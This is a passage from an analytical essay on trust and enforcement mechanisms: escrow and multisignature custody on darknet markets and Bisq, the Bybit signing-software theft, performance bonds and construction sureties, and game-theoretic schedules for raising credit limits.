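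A trader also needs to know who holds the third key. On OpenBazaar, a marketplace without a central operator, the buyer and seller agree on a mediator, according to *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains*. On an ordinary darknet market the operator is the mediator, and users may not notice when the operator changes. Dutch police took over Hansa, a market with 3,600 dealers, instead of simply shutting it down, two officers told WIRED. Police who take over a market this way also get its key and its vote in every dispute.

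### When either side can refuse

If the market disappears, the buyer and seller can still release the money, but only if both sign. Their two-of-three custody becomes two-of-two, so either side can refuse to sign until the other meets its demands.

Bisq, a peer-to-peer exchange where people trade bitcoin for ordinary money, has used both arrangements. It opened in 2016 with two-of-three custody and chose an arbitrator at random from a pool to hold the third key. By Bisq's account, a dishonest arbitrator could pose as a trader and wait for the system to assign him to his own trade. With ten arbitrators in the pool, this would happen in about one in ten of his trades. Bisq worried more that a hacker could take control of an arbitrator's software, accept every open offer, and then sign as both trader and arbitrator. As the exchange grew, a single break-in could have cost its users millions.

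The arbitrators had few real disputes to justify this risk. In *Proposal for new trade protocol without the need for arbitrators*, Karrer (2018) recalled "maybe 1 or 2". Nearly all the other cases involved software bugs, bank problems and users' mistakes. Karrer proposed that only the two traders hold keys, an arrangement Bisq had rejected before its launch for fear of blackmail.

Karrer illustrated the danger with a trade of one bitcoin for $6,000. The seller locks up the bitcoin and a deposit of 0.1, and the buyer locks up a deposit of 0.1. Before sending the dollars, the buyer can refuse to go on unless they split the locked 1.2 bitcoin equally, which would give him 0.6 for a stake of 0.1. The seller would lose 0.5 bitcoin by agreeing and 1.1 by refusing.

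Once the buyer has paid, the seller has the advantage. He already has $6,000 for his bitcoin, so he risks only his deposit, while the buyer could lose the $6,000 and his own deposit. The seller can now demand the same equal division.

Changing the deposits does not remove the problem. If the buyer deposits b and the seller deposits s in a trade for one bitcoin, with all amounts measured in bitcoin, the seller has 1 + s at stake before payment and the buyer has b. After payment, the buyer has 1 + b at stake and the seller has s. To make the stakes equal at both stages, b would have to be both one bitcoin more than s and one bitcoin less. Very large deposits make the difference relatively small, but Karrer questioned whether anyone would lock up 100 bitcoins to trade one.

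Some designers have tried to discourage lying by destroying the money whenever the traders disagree. Suppose the price is $100. The buyer pays in $200 and the seller pays in $100. If both report delivery, the seller receives $200 and the buyer $100. If both report that nothing came, each gets back what they paid in. If their reports conflict, the contract destroys all $300.

Goharshady (2021) points out in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* that on a public ledger one trader reports first and the other can see that report. The first trader can therefore press the other to confirm a lie, even where honesty seems the best choice if both report at the same moment. A seller who has shipped nothing can report delivery, and the buyer then gets $100 back if she confirms the lie and nothing if she tells the truth. A buyer who has the goods can do the same to the seller by denying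 that they arrived. Sealed reports don't help, because the cheat wants the other trader to know what he has reported and can send her the code that opens his report.

Goharshady concludes that a contract between purely self-interested traders must either rely on a third party or leave at least one side open to extortion. Real victims, though, may prefer losing money to rewarding a cheat. In this example, a seller who ships nothing gains $100 if the buyer gives in and loses $100 if she refuses, so to profit on average, he needs more than half of buyers to give in. If he could have earned $25 honestly, cheating earns him more only if more than five-eighths give in. Karrer thought most people would refuse only up to a certain amount. Under two-of-two custody, the money also stays locked instead of disappearing, so a victim who refuses today may give in years later if bitcoin has become much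 more valuable.

Bisq adopted two-of-two custody in 2019. At the start of a trade, both sides also sign a transaction that would send all the locked money to the organization of Bisq's token holders. Either side can publish this transaction only after a delay (20 days for trades in ordinary money). If one trader refuses to cooperate, the other can then publish it and ask the organization for compensation. Karrer had suggested paying back perhaps 90% of the loss. A seller with 1.1 bitcoin locked up could then expect 0.99 if his claim succeeded, so he would have little reason to accept 0.6, and the blackmailer would lose his own deposit. Bisq still relies on a third party to decide on compensation, but that party cannot sign away the money during a trade.

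### Why central escrow survived

Darknet users began discussing alternatives to central escrow soon after the first large losses. Horton-Eddison and Di Cristofaro analyzed more than 70,000 mentions of escrow on the forums of Silk Road and its successor, Silk Road 2.0. On the original site, "centralized" was not among the thousand words most closely associated with escrow, but on Silk Road 2.0 it ranked 12th. Mentions of decentralizing escrow averaged about 19 a month after the FBI's seizure and 26 a month after the theft of February 2014. Users also talked more about doing without escrow, with "without" rising from 112th to 13th and paying early from 95th to 52nd. A buyer who pays early leaves nothing in escrow for the operators to steal, but he has to trust the seller to deliver.

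In July 2017, Horton-Eddison reported that four of the five most popular markets offered multisignature custody, and expected central escrow to disappear soon. But when Georgoulias and colleagues examined 41 markets in 2021, ordinary escrow was still the main way to pay, although many markets supported multisignature payments in Bitcoin. DarkFox charged a lower commission for multisignature sales, 4% instead of 5%. In 2025, Abacus still ran a central deposit wallet alongside multisignature. None of these reports measured what share of sales used multisignature.

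For a small purchase, the protection may not be worth the trouble. The six markets that Wang and colleagues followed lasted about two years on average. Of the 21 closures they classified, 15 were thefts or police seizures, either of which can cost users their escrowed money. If an order spends two weeks in escrow, the chance of such a closure during that time is about 1.35%, which is an expected loss of about $1.35 on a $100 order. The true risk is probably somewhat higher, because markets often close when they are busiest.

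To avoid that loss, the buyer has to create a key, keep it safe and sign the right transaction. Horton-Eddison thought this was too complicated for many beginners, especially without a simple graphical interface. A seller has more reason to make the effort. The insider who announced Evolution's theft said he had over $20,000 of his own in escrow there. But a seller who insists on multisignature custody may lose customers who don't want to learn it.

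Multisignature custody is also slower, because each order needs its own payment on the Bitcoin ledger, whereas a buyer with money in his account on the site can spend it at once. It also gives buyers less privacy, which matters when they are buying drugs. The ledger is public, and Goldfeder and colleagues note that observers can recognize two-of-three transactions and may be able to tell which ones led to disputes.

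Many darknet traders now prefer Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides the sender, the recipient and the amount. According to TRM Labs, nearly half of the markets that opened in 2024 accepted only Monero, up from just over a third in 2023. This shift may have made multisignature custody rarer, since the markets that Georgoulias and colleagues described offered it for Bitcoin.

A central wallet gives operators something to steal and can earn them fees. Dark0de Reborn, for example, took 2.5% of every withdrawal. But a market that holds less money attracts fewer hackers and has less to lose in a police raid, which may explain DarkFox's discount. An operator who plans to steal eventually could also offer both systems, so that multisignature custody reassures cautious customers while everyone else keeps paying into the central wallet.

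### Signers who fail together

Companies that hold large amounts of cryptocurrency often require several employees to approve a transfer, so that one dishonest employee or one stolen key is not enough to take the money. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, protected one of its main wallets this way, but thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from that wallet on 21 February 2025. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

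Bybit's signers thought they were approving a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets. The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. The page displayed the routine transfer but sent the signers a different transaction to sign, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signers' hardware devices kept their keys secret but didn't show the transaction in a form the signers could easily check, so the attackers obtained genuine signatures from honest people without stealing any keys.

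The benefit of extra signatures depends on how independently the signers fail. Suppose a wallet requires three signatures out of five, and an attacker has a 1% chance of obtaining each key in a given year. If those chances are independent, he obtains at least three keys about once in 100,000 years. Now suppose all five signers review transactions with the same software, and he has a 1% chance a year of altering it. He can then empty the wallet about once in 100 years. Requiring all five signatures would not help, because the altered software would deceive every signer.

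The buyer and seller in a darknet sale are more independent in one respect, because each has a reason to stop the other from cheating. But they may rely on the market's website to create the two-of-three address. A dishonest operator could give them an address that only he controls. Unless one of them checked it with other software, they would be using central escrow without knowing it.

Signers can reduce this danger by using software from different suppliers and by confirming the purpose of a transfer through a separate channel. They also have to read each request carefully, which is hard when almost every request is legitimate. A signer who catches 90% of the bad transactions he reads, but reads only 10% of requests, will stop 9% of the bad ones. Bybit could also have limited its loss by keeping less ether in each wallet, since one fraudulent approval gave the attackers everything in the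 wallet.

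## Performance bonds forfeited on default

A customer who leaves a $5,000 diamond with a jeweler to be reset in a ring can ask him for a deposit, called a performance bond. Suppose he deposits $6,000 with a third party, who will return the money to him when the customer has her ring, or pay it to her if he disappears. If he stole the diamond, he would then lose $1,000 overall.

Entry fees, collateral and insurance resemble performance bonds but have different effects. A seller never gets an entry fee back, however he behaves. The fee may discourage a cheat from returning under a new name, but it gives a seller who is about to retire no reason to ship his last orders. Collateral secures a debt, so a pawnbroker keeps the watch if the borrower doesn't repay, whatever the reason. Insurance pays the victim and may cost the culprit nothing.

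Builders use both bonds and insurance against subcontractors who fail to finish. *Subcontractor Default Insurance (SDI)* (Bausman, 2024) compares the two. It describes a surety bond as a three-party agreement in which a company, the surety, guarantees one party's work to another. If the surety has to pay, it can demand the money back from the party that failed.

### How large the bond must be

Write p for the chance that cheating leads to forfeiture, and leave out punishment by courts or police. A seller who takes the money and vanishes gives up his continuation value whether or not anyone seizes his bond. The bond deters him if

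p × B > X − V, or B > (X − V) ÷ p.

A seller who cheats secretly and stays in business loses V only if someone catches him. To deter him, the bond has to satisfy

p × (B + V) > X, or B > X ÷ p − V.

The table applies both formulas to the seller from the earlier example, who holds $40,000 of prepaid orders and expects to stop trading in six months, so V is $15,100.

| Chance of forfeiture | Bond needed if he would vanish | Bond needed if he would cheat secretly and stay |
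|---|---|---|
| 100% | $24,900 | $24,900 |
| 50% | $49,800 | $64,900 |
| 10% | $249,000 | $384,900 |

In these figures, the bond is money the seller could otherwise have today. If he gets it back only when he closes in six months, each dollar of it is worth about 74 cents to him now, and the smallest bond in the table rises from $24,900 to $33,900 unless the holder pays him interest. The holder has to keep the bond until buyers have checked the last order, because a seller who gets it back earlier can then cheat without losing it.

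*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) models an employer who chooses both how closely to watch its workers and how large a bond to demand from them. Because watching costs money and a bond costs the employer nothing, the cheapest way to prevent shirking is to spend nothing on watching and demand a bond equal to the gain from shirking divided by the small chance of noticing it by accident. Real employers, however, spend heavily on watching. In 1983 about 7% of workers in the American private sector outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and firms checked every expense claim when they could have checked a few and punished the cheats severely.

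### Entrance fees and deferred pay

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered one way to keep officials from taking bribes, which is to pay them so well that they won't risk the job. If a bribe is worth $5,000 and an official who takes it has a one-in-five chance of losing his post, the post has to be worth at least $25,000 more to him than his next-best job. Paying every official that premium is expensive, but the government can recover the cost by charging each recruit a $25,000 entrance fee.

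The fee an official pays up front works as a bond. An honest official gets it back through higher pay, while a corrupt one who loses his post also loses whatever he has not yet recovered. Some of the repayment has to come at the end of his service, for example as a pension, or he would have nothing left to lose in his last year.

If recruits can't post a bond when they are hired, an employer can underpay them at first and make up the difference later. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, showed why this is an imperfect substitute for an upfront bond. Suppose shirking is worth $500 a month to a worker and carries a 5% chance per month of dismissal, so he needs $10,000 at stake before he will work properly. If the employer holds back $1,000 a month, reaching that sum takes ten months, and until then he gains by shirking. Akerlof and Katz suggested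 putting newcomers in jobs that are easy to monitor until they have enough to lose.

A marketplace could build up a seller's bond in the same way by keeping part of each payment. If it kept 10% of $10,000 in monthly sales, the bond would reach $24,900 in 25 months.

### Why large bonds are rare

Ritter and Taylor (1997) report in *Economic Models of Employee Motivation* that jobs requiring an explicit bond are extremely rare. An obvious reason is that honest applicants may not have the money. Dickens and colleagues doubted that this explained much in the labor market, since most workers have some savings and employers don't ask for even those. The burden could be serious for a small seller. At a discount rate of 5% a month, locking up $24,900 costs him about $1,250 a month, more than two-fifths of the $3,000 he earns.

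The holder of the bond may also cheat. An employer who can keep a worker's bond by accusing him of shirking has a reason to accuse him falsely. Some baseball teams give players' fines to charity, which removes the direct profit, but Dickens and colleagues point out that an employer could still use the threat of forfeiture to extract longer hours or lower pay. They did not think employer cheating was the main obstacle to bonds either. If it were, large firms with good reputations should be able to demand bigger bonds and pay lower wages, but they pay higher wages. Operators of darknet markets have much less reputation to protect, and they could steal a seller's deposit just as they could steal a buyer's money held in central escrow.

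Even an honest holder can take an innocent seller's bond by mistake. If the chance of this is 1% a year, a $24,900 bond costs the seller an average of $249 a year, and a $384,900 bond costs $3,849. A large bond can make up for weak detection only if the holder rarely blames innocent sellers, which is hard when parcels go missing in the post.

The law also limits the size of bonds. Suppose the jeweler could gain $4,000 by replacing the diamond with a cheaper stone, and only one customer in ten would have the stone checked. If we ignore his future business, a bond would have to exceed $40,000 to deter him, ten times what the customer lost. American and English courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that sets damages far above the loss, which they regard as a penalty. They don't usually treat dismissal as a penalty, even when it costs a worker years of seniority pay. An employer can therefore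 often threaten a worker with the loss of a valuable job even where courts would not let it keep an equally large deposit.

Dickens and colleagues suspected that fairness mattered most. Workers may resent an employer who asks for a bond, and managers hesitate to impose a punishment that seems much worse than the offense. In the formula, raising the bond B may lower p, the chance that anyone will enforce it, and doubling B achieves nothing if p halves as a result.

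Deposits are common where customers can easily go elsewhere. A bicycle rental shop can refuse to serve a customer who damages a bicycle, but he can rent from another shop the next day. The threat of being refused does little to deter him, so the shop holds a deposit.

A penalty that isn't collected in advance also can't take more than the seller has. A contract might require a seller with $10,000 to pay $50,000 if he steals, but this deters him no more than a $10,000 penalty would. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. A deposit makes the money collectable, but a seller with $10,000 still can't post $24,900.

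### The deposit on AlphaBay

AlphaBay took a $300 deposit from sellers, who could lose it by cheating. The average listing that Andrei and colleagues studied was for $938 of drugs, so a single undelivered order at that price would have brought in more than three times the deposit. They concluded that the gain from cheating on very valuable orders was far greater than the deposit and the damage to the seller's reputation combined.

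The $300 deposit was more useful against throwaway accounts than against established sellers. A cheat who took advance payment of $50 per order needed more than six victims to make a profit. If complaints closed his account after three, he had a net loss of $150 and needed another $300 to open a new account. Opening nine accounts to crowd out an honest rival would have tied up $2,700. But a seller with a good record could ignore the deposit when he decided to cheat his buyers and leave. Tony76's final sale on Silk Road may have brought in $100,000, and forfeiting a $300 deposit would have reduced that by 0.3%.

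A small deposit may also reassure buyers more than it should, as the smaller stake did in Bracht and Feltovich's experiment.

A market could instead require a deposit that grows with the seller's undelivered prepaid orders. To stop a seller with no future business from taking $40,000, the market would need to hold at least $40,000 of his money. He would then lock up $40,000 to receive $40,000 early, which leaves him no better off than escrow would. AlphaBay's operators would also have had much more to steal. If each of the 2,566 sellers in the study had a $300 deposit on the site, the operators held about $770,000. With deposits of $40,000 each, they would have held more than $100 million.

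### Guarantors with money to lose

In construction, the contractor usually pays a surety to promise the money instead of depositing it himself. The United States began requiring bonds on federally funded projects in 1894, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.102-1 General* (2026) requires them on federal construction contracts above $150,000, with a few exceptions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) specifies that the bond normally covers the full contract price.

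*Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2018) describes how sureties screen and monitor contractors. Before a contractor bids, the surety examines his finances, experience, management and unfinished work. It may refuse to bond him or charge a higher premium, which he adds to his bid. Premiums usually run from 0.5% to 3% of the contract price. After he wins, the surety has a right to information about progress and payments, and the contractor and the government need its consent to change the contract's terms.

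Sureties also limit how much work they will guarantee for one contractor, with one limit for any single job and another for the total of all unfinished jobs. If these limits are $5 million and $12 million, a contractor with $9 million of unfinished work can take on a new job of up to $3 million. Without the second limit, a contractor could win many jobs of acceptable size and use the advance payments on new ones to cover losses on old ones. The U.S. Treasury in turn limits the size of the bonds that each surety may issue.

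If the contractor fails, the project owner has to declare the contractor in default. The surety investigates before it pays, which gives an innocent contractor some protection against an owner who wants to seize the bond. The surety has money at stake and may be slow to accept a valid claim, although the Arizona Department of Transportation (2019) calls its investigation impartial. Once the surety accepts a claim, it can finance the contractor, bring in a replacement, seek new bids or pay out the bond.

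The surety has good reason to choose its contractors carefully. On a $10 million job at a 1% premium, it earns $100,000. If the contractor fails and finishing the job costs $2 million more than the project owner still has to pay, the surety loses as much as it earns in premiums on 20 such jobs, minus whatever it recovers from the contractor. To improve its chances of recovery, a surety often requires the owners of a small contracting firm to pledge their personal assets too.

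A letter of credit, which is common in Europe, gives a weaker incentive to screen contractors. The bank promises to pay the buyer on demand but first makes the contractor pledge assets to cover the payment, so it has little reason to check whether he can do the work. The pledge also reduces how much the contractor can borrow, and requiring it excludes sound firms with few assets.

Competition makes the surety's scrutiny more important. Suppose a job is equally likely to cost $800,000 or $1.4 million. A firm that can pay for its losses has to bid $1.1 million to break even. A firm with only $200,000 in assets can bid $1 million, because it gains $200,000 in the good case and loses only its $200,000 in the bad one. It wins the contract, but half the time it goes bankrupt and leaves the work unfinished. If the firm needs a bond, the surety has to cover the remaining $200,000 loss in the bad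 case, so it must charge at least $100,000. That raises the weak firm's bid to $1.1 million and removes its advantage.

### Evidence from federal contracts

On 1 October 2010, the government raised the threshold for bonds on federal construction contracts from $100,000 to $150,000 to account for inflation. Construction contracts between those amounts no longer needed a bond, but they also became exempt from many of the government's own checks. To separate the two effects, Giuffrida and Rovigatti estimated the effect of dropping the checks alone, using contracts for other services that became exempt from the same checks but had never needed bonds. They used contracts above $150,000, where the rules stayed the same, to allow for other changes over time.

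Each contract's score is its planned time or cost divided by that same amount plus any overrun, so a 200-day job that finishes 50 days late scores 0.8. Without bonds, construction contracts scored 9% lower on time and 4.2% lower on cost. The published version, *Supplier selection and contract enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2022), estimates that bonding improves outcomes by 10.5% for delays and 3.7% for extra costs. After subtracting premiums, it estimates savings of about 4% of the federal construction budget, and 16% for mid-size projects.

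The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on delays. When the 2018 analysis used contracts below $100,000 as the comparison group, the estimated effect on delays fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect on cost remained. Both effects appeared only after the analysis adjusted for differences between government offices.

The winners also changed. Among newcomers, meaning firms that began winning contracts in the affected range after 2010, 15% had previously won only smaller contracts. Around two other dates, when the rule did not change, the figures were 5% and 10%. Limited-liability firms made up 21% of the newcomers, compared with 12% around the earlier date and 19% around the later one. Giuffrida and Rovigatti see this as a sign that sureties had been keeping weaker firms out. The evidence is suggestive at best because the groups were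 small, with 165 newcomers in the main comparison.

### Default rates and the price of protection

The Federal Highway Administration (2014) surveyed state highway agencies and found an average default rate of 0.46%, with 0.69% in the worst state. *Performance Bond* (Kraft, Park and Gransberg, 2014) reports that a bond added an average of 1.5% to the cost of a project. At these rates, an agency with $100 million of contracts would pay $1.5 million for bonds, and contractors would default on about $460,000 of those contracts. Even if the agency would have lost the full value of the defaulted contracts without bonds, the bonds would cost more than three times what they saved.

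The Federal Highway Administration's analysis accounted for project size, delays and the cost of seeking new bids. At the average default rate, bonds cost more than they saved on projects of every size. At the highest state default rate, they paid for themselves on projects above about $10 million but not on those between $100,000 and $1 million. The study recommended requiring bonds only for projects above a threshold somewhere between $1 million and $10 million.

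Giuffrida and Rovigatti found savings on contracts worth only $100,000 to $150,000. The two results are compatible because the highway study counted benefits only after a contractor had defaulted, while Giuffrida and Rovigatti measured delays and overruns on projects that contractors mostly finished. They also argue that defaults may be rare because sureties reject the contractors most likely to fail. The highway study could not test this because it had no unbonded projects for comparison.

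The direct comparisons of bonded and unbonded projects come from the surety industry. The Surety and Fidelity Association of America, a trade body, says in a fact sheet that unbonded projects are "perhaps" ten times as likely to default, and puts the loss from a default on a typical $35 million project at $8 million (SFAA, 2023). If 4.6% of such projects, ten times the highway rate, defaulted without bonds, the average loss would be $368,000 per project, or about 1.05% of its price. On the industry's figures, a bond would be worth buying at a premium of 0.5% but not at 1.5%.

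Other industry statistics rely heavily on opinion. An Ernst & Young study that the association publicized, SFAA (2025), drew on a survey of developers and interviews with experts, and found that bonded projects generally did better. *About Surety Bonding*, from NASBP, another trade body, says that unbonded projects take nearly twice as long to complete after a default as bonded ones.

### Weak firms and dishonest ones

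Even an accurate comparison of default rates would not show how much bonds change behavior. Suppose that 90 of 100 contractors each have a 0.5% chance of defaulting and the other ten have a 10% chance. If sureties reject those ten, and they take unbonded work instead, contractors on unbonded projects will default 20 times as often as those on bonded ones, even if no contractor works harder because of a bond. Screening out weak firms protects project owners, but it is different from deterring a capable firm that would profit from cheating.

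Sureties mainly screen for financial strength. Kraft and colleagues found that two companies with the same financial assets could obtain the same bonds, even if one did much better work. A surety loses money only if the contractor can't cover the cost of his own failure, so a rich contractor is a safe customer even if his work is mediocre. A rich but dishonest contractor is also safe, provided the surety can reach his assets.

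A performance bond deters a contractor from defaulting only if he expects to pay for it. If he abandons a half-built school, everyone will know, and the surety has the money and lawyers to pursue him. He will also struggle to get another bond, which shuts him out of most public work. But if he saves $50,000 by using weaker concrete, and there is a one in 20 chance that anyone tests it, he comes out ahead on average unless getting caught would cost him at least $1 million.

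Closer monitoring would raise that chance, but it is unclear how closely sureties monitor. In the highway study, none of the five state agencies examined in detail knew of a surety that had become involved in a project before the agency asked. Giuffrida and Rovigatti's results do not rule out some effect of monitoring, but their study measured delays and extra costs, which incompetence can cause as easily as dishonesty.

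Screening also turns away firms that would have done the work well. *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites* presents evidence that federal bonding requirements keep out businesses owned by women and minorities, and argues for reconsidering them on smaller projects. Asking for a smaller bond may not lower the premium, which sureties generally base on the full contract value, according to National Academies Press. A new contractor with little capital usually has to start with jobs small enough that a surety will bond them, and ask for higher limits as he completes them.

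## How fast a credit limit should rise

A borrower whose bank lends him $500 first and $5,000 later is on a rising limit, and so is a contractor who works up from small bonded jobs to large ones. Starting small keeps losses low while the truster knows little about the other party, and it may lead dishonest parties to reveal themselves before much is at stake.

A borrower with a $200 limit can't cost the lender more than $200, whether he is a cheat or just unlucky. A low limit can also expose a cheat early, but he will run off with $200 only if he doesn't expect a much larger limit soon. If the lender raises the limit to $10,000 after three repayments, any cheat willing to wait will make the three repayments and then take the $10,000.

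*Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* gives another reason to keep early limits low. In its model, incentive problems can be worst among borrowers with very short records, who have no good reputation to lose yet. The problems become less severe for borrowers who acquire one.

### The waiting rule

Suppose a trusted party has a limit of L this month, and the limit grows by a fraction g every month. Honest work earns him a share m of the limit each month, and a dollar next month is worth d to him today. He has posted no bond and expects no punishment. If he takes the limit now, he gets L. If he waits a month and then takes it, he earns mL now and gets (1 + g)L next month, which is worth d(1 + g)L today. Waiting is better when

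mL + d(1 + g)L > L, or m + d(1 + g) > 1.

L cancels out, so only the rate of growth matters. With d = 0.95 and m = 0.02, he waits if the limit grows by more than 0.98 ÷ 0.95 − 1, or about 3.2% a month. If the limit is $1,000 and grows by 2%, waiting is worth $20 + 0.95 × $1,020 = $989, so he takes the $1,000 now. At 10% growth, waiting is worth $1,065, so he waits. He faces the same choice with a larger limit each month, and keeps waiting until the limit stops growing.

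At that point he can take L today or earn mL every month from now on, which is worth mL ÷ (1 − d). He will therefore stay honest only if m is at least 1 − d, which is 5% here. Someone who earns 2% will steal the limit as soon as it reaches its ceiling. The seller in the earlier example earned $3,000 a month on $40,000 of prepaid orders, or 7.5%, so he would stay honest as long as he expected the trade to continue indefinitely.

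The rule simplifies a condition from a model in Hua and Watson's *Starting small in project choice* (2022). The rule assumes that the truster sees the betrayal, that the betrayal ends the relationship for good, and that the cheat takes the whole limit. If escrow let him take only a fifth of it, he would need to earn only 1% a month to stay honest at the ceiling. If complaints came so late that he could take the limit twice, he would need to earn 10%.

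The second assumption also fails if a cheat can return under another name. Starting small helps here in a different way, as Hua and Watson explain in their summary of a model by Ghosh and Ray. If every new relationship starts at a low level, a cheat who changes partners has to start low again, which punishes him even if the new partner knows nothing about him.

The rule compares only one month with the next, so a truster can't satisfy it by holding the limit still and then raising it sharply. Suppose the $1,000 limit stays the same for one month and then doubles. For this cheat, waiting one month is worth only $970, but waiting two is worth $1,844. The truster would have to keep the limit at $1,000 for 20 months before doubling it to make the cheat take the $1,000 at once. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson give similar advice for a two-round game, where the second stake should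 be larger than the first but not too much larger.

The truster also has to guess how patient the cheat is. The table shows the fastest growth rate at which a cheat with m = 0.02 still steals early, and how long a limit takes to rise from $100 to $10,000 at that rate.

| Value today of a dollar next month | Fastest growth per month | Months from $100 to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 22.5% | 23 |
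| $0.90 | 8.9% | 54 |
| $0.95 | 3.2% | 148 |
| $0.97 | 1.0% | 449 |

At $0.98, he is patient enough to stay honest at the ceiling, so the truster doesn't need to screen him out. The hardest cheats to expose are almost patient enough to be honest. A schedule can expose an impatient thief within two years, but it would take 12 years to reach the same ceiling if it had to expose the cheat in the third row, and 37 years for the cheat in the fourth.

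### Ability and motive

Some trusters worry less about theft than about incompetence, and they can raise the limit much faster. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, modeled firms in rich countries that look for suppliers in poorer ones. They drew on Egan and Mody's survey of American buyers, who often began with a small order for a simple product to test whether the supplier's managers and workers could meet their requirements.

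In the model, a firm that finds a possible supplier can invest in a large project at once, run a small trial first, or look for someone else. Suppose the project costs $100,000, which the firm can't recover, and brings in $300,000 if the supplier is competent and nothing if he isn't. A trial costs $10,000, always shows whether he is competent, and delays the project by one period, which reduces its value by 5%. Finding another supplier is too expensive. The firm's expected profit is then as follows.

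| Chance that the supplier is competent | Invest at once | Run a trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$85,000 | −$500 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $85,000 |
| 90% | $170,000 | $161,000 |

The firm should walk away in the first case, run a trial in the second, and invest at once in the third. Rauch and Watson prove in general that trials are best for middling prospects. They also find that trials are more likely when the project is riskier and when other suppliers are harder to find. If a replacement were easy to find, a firm with doubts could try someone else.

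After a successful trial, the firm moves straight to the large project. This makes sense if the firm doubted only the supplier's ability. But a dishonest supplier can also pass a $10,000 trial, then cheat once the firm invests $100,000. Rauch and Watson acknowledge the problem of motive but rely mainly on monitoring to address it, since buyers in this kind of trade often inspect their suppliers' work.

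### Schedules for dishonest partners

Sobel studied motive in a model of repeated loans. The lender doesn't know whether the borrower is a friend or an enemy and chooses how much to lend each time. In equilibrium, the loans grow gradually.

Watson extended the idea to partners who are unsure of each other and set the stakes together. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), he proved that two honest partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first, if they can start with small enough stakes. His proof doesn't establish how long they will need. *Starting small to communicate* (2020) reaches a stronger conclusion about relationships in which one side supplies information and the other acts on it. If their interests may conflict sharply, rising stakes are the only equilibrium of the kind the paper considers.

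In *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, Kreps (2018) worked out the best schedule when only one side is in doubt. Alice decides each period how much to trust Bob. Some dishonest types dislike dealing with her at all, and she can screen them out by asking whether Bob wants to go ahead. The dangerous type says yes because he wants one chance to cheat her. He loses something each period he behaves well, so his m in the waiting rule is negative. Alice can therefore raise his limit faster than she could if he also profited from honest work.

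Suppose that Alice gains 1 each period if she trusts Bob at full scale and he treats her well, and loses 7 if he cheats. There is an even chance that he is dishonest. A dishonest Bob gains 3 by cheating and loses 1 each period he behaves well. All these amounts are proportional to how far she trusts him. With a discount factor of 0.9, trusting him fully from the start is worth 1.5 to Alice on average. Her best schedule starts at 21% of full scale and rises by 48% each period, through 31%, 46% and 68%, to 100%. At that rate a dishonest Bob gains nothing by waiting to cheat. Kreps assumes that when he is indifferent, he does what is better for Alice and cheats at once, so she loses about 1.5 instead of 7. The schedule more than doubles her expected payoff, to about 3.2.

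In Kreps's model, Alice prefers Bob to betray her early if she would lose more than he would gain, and late if he would gain more than she would lose. For example, if cheating were worth 25 to Bob instead of 3, Alice's best schedule would start at 36% of full scale and rise by about 16% a period, and she would prefer him to wait until it reached full scale. He would treat her well for seven periods first, and the loss would matter less to her because it would come later. Her expected payoff would be about 3.6.

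Alice does worse when she is unsure which type of dishonest Bob she may face. If 70% of dishonest Bobs gain 3 from cheating and the rest gain 25, her best schedule is a compromise worth about 3.1, which is less than she could expect against either type alone.

Hua and Watson allow for a range of dishonest types. A manager chooses how much responsibility to give a worker, who knows how much he would gain by betraying her. In every equilibrium with some trust, the workers who gain most from betrayal are the first to betray her. If the manager could offer only full responsibility or none, and honest workers were rare enough, she would offer none. If she can start small, she can always build a lasting relationship with honest workers.

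They solve one case exactly. Suppose both sides discount the future at 10% a month, and dishonest workers would gain between 10 and 30 months' honest earnings by betraying the manager. When a worker betrays her, she loses one month's benefit at his current level of responsibility. If a third of workers are honest, she starts at about 30% of full responsibility, and if a fifth are honest, at about 17%. With a third honest, their formula implies that a worker with a clean record reaches 82% after 25 months but needs another 58 months to reach 100%. The dishonest workers who remain after 25 months would gain barely more from betrayal than from honesty, so the manager has to raise the level very slowly to get them to betray her before they reach full responsibility.

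### The temptation to speed up

These schedules work only if the truster keeps to them. In Kreps's first example, a dishonest Bob cheats in the first period, so if he treats Alice well, she knows he is honest. They would then both prefer to skip the remaining steps and go straight to full scale. But if a dishonest Bob expects her to do this, he will not cheat in the first period, and his good behavior will no longer show that he is honest. He would get 0.6 by cheating at 21% of full scale, but 2.5 by behaving well once and then cheating at full scale.

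When cheats are waiting for the full limit, the truster has the opposite temptation, which is to delay. If she expects a betrayal next month, she would like to postpone the final increase and get another month of good service. The following month she would want to postpone it again. Cheats who expect her to keep postponing have no reason to wait for the full limit.

Hua and Watson look for schedules on which the manager would never want to jump ahead or stall. On such a schedule, a few dishonest workers betray her in each period and the level rises only gradually. Jumping ahead would expose her to too many of the remaining dishonest workers, while stalling would delay her gains from honest workers for no benefit. As the periods become very short, only one such schedule with any trust remains.

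Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, found a similar result for two partners who are uncertain about each other. If they can revise their arrangement as they learn, a strong condition on those revisions selects a single rising path, on which stakes rise faster than when only one side is uncertain. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the partners can bind themselves in advance, and honest and dishonest types generally separate quickly. Partners who can't bind themselves therefore take longer to learn whether the other is honest.

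Kreps suggests that a truster who deals with many people over time can commit to a schedule more easily. An employer who promotes one worker early shows all the others that the schedule is negotiable. A bank can publish its schedule and forbid its loan officers to make exceptions. But it will then refuse some customers who are almost certainly honest, and a competitor can offer those customers more.

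### A limit tied to net benefit

The schedules above depend on estimates of how patient cheats are, how much they earn from honest work and how common they are. A truster who can't estimate these can keep the limit at or below the net benefit she has received from the trusted party so far. Then if he takes the full limit, she is no worse off than if she had never dealt with him. This rule makes precise the advice that a limit should rise more slowly than his record.

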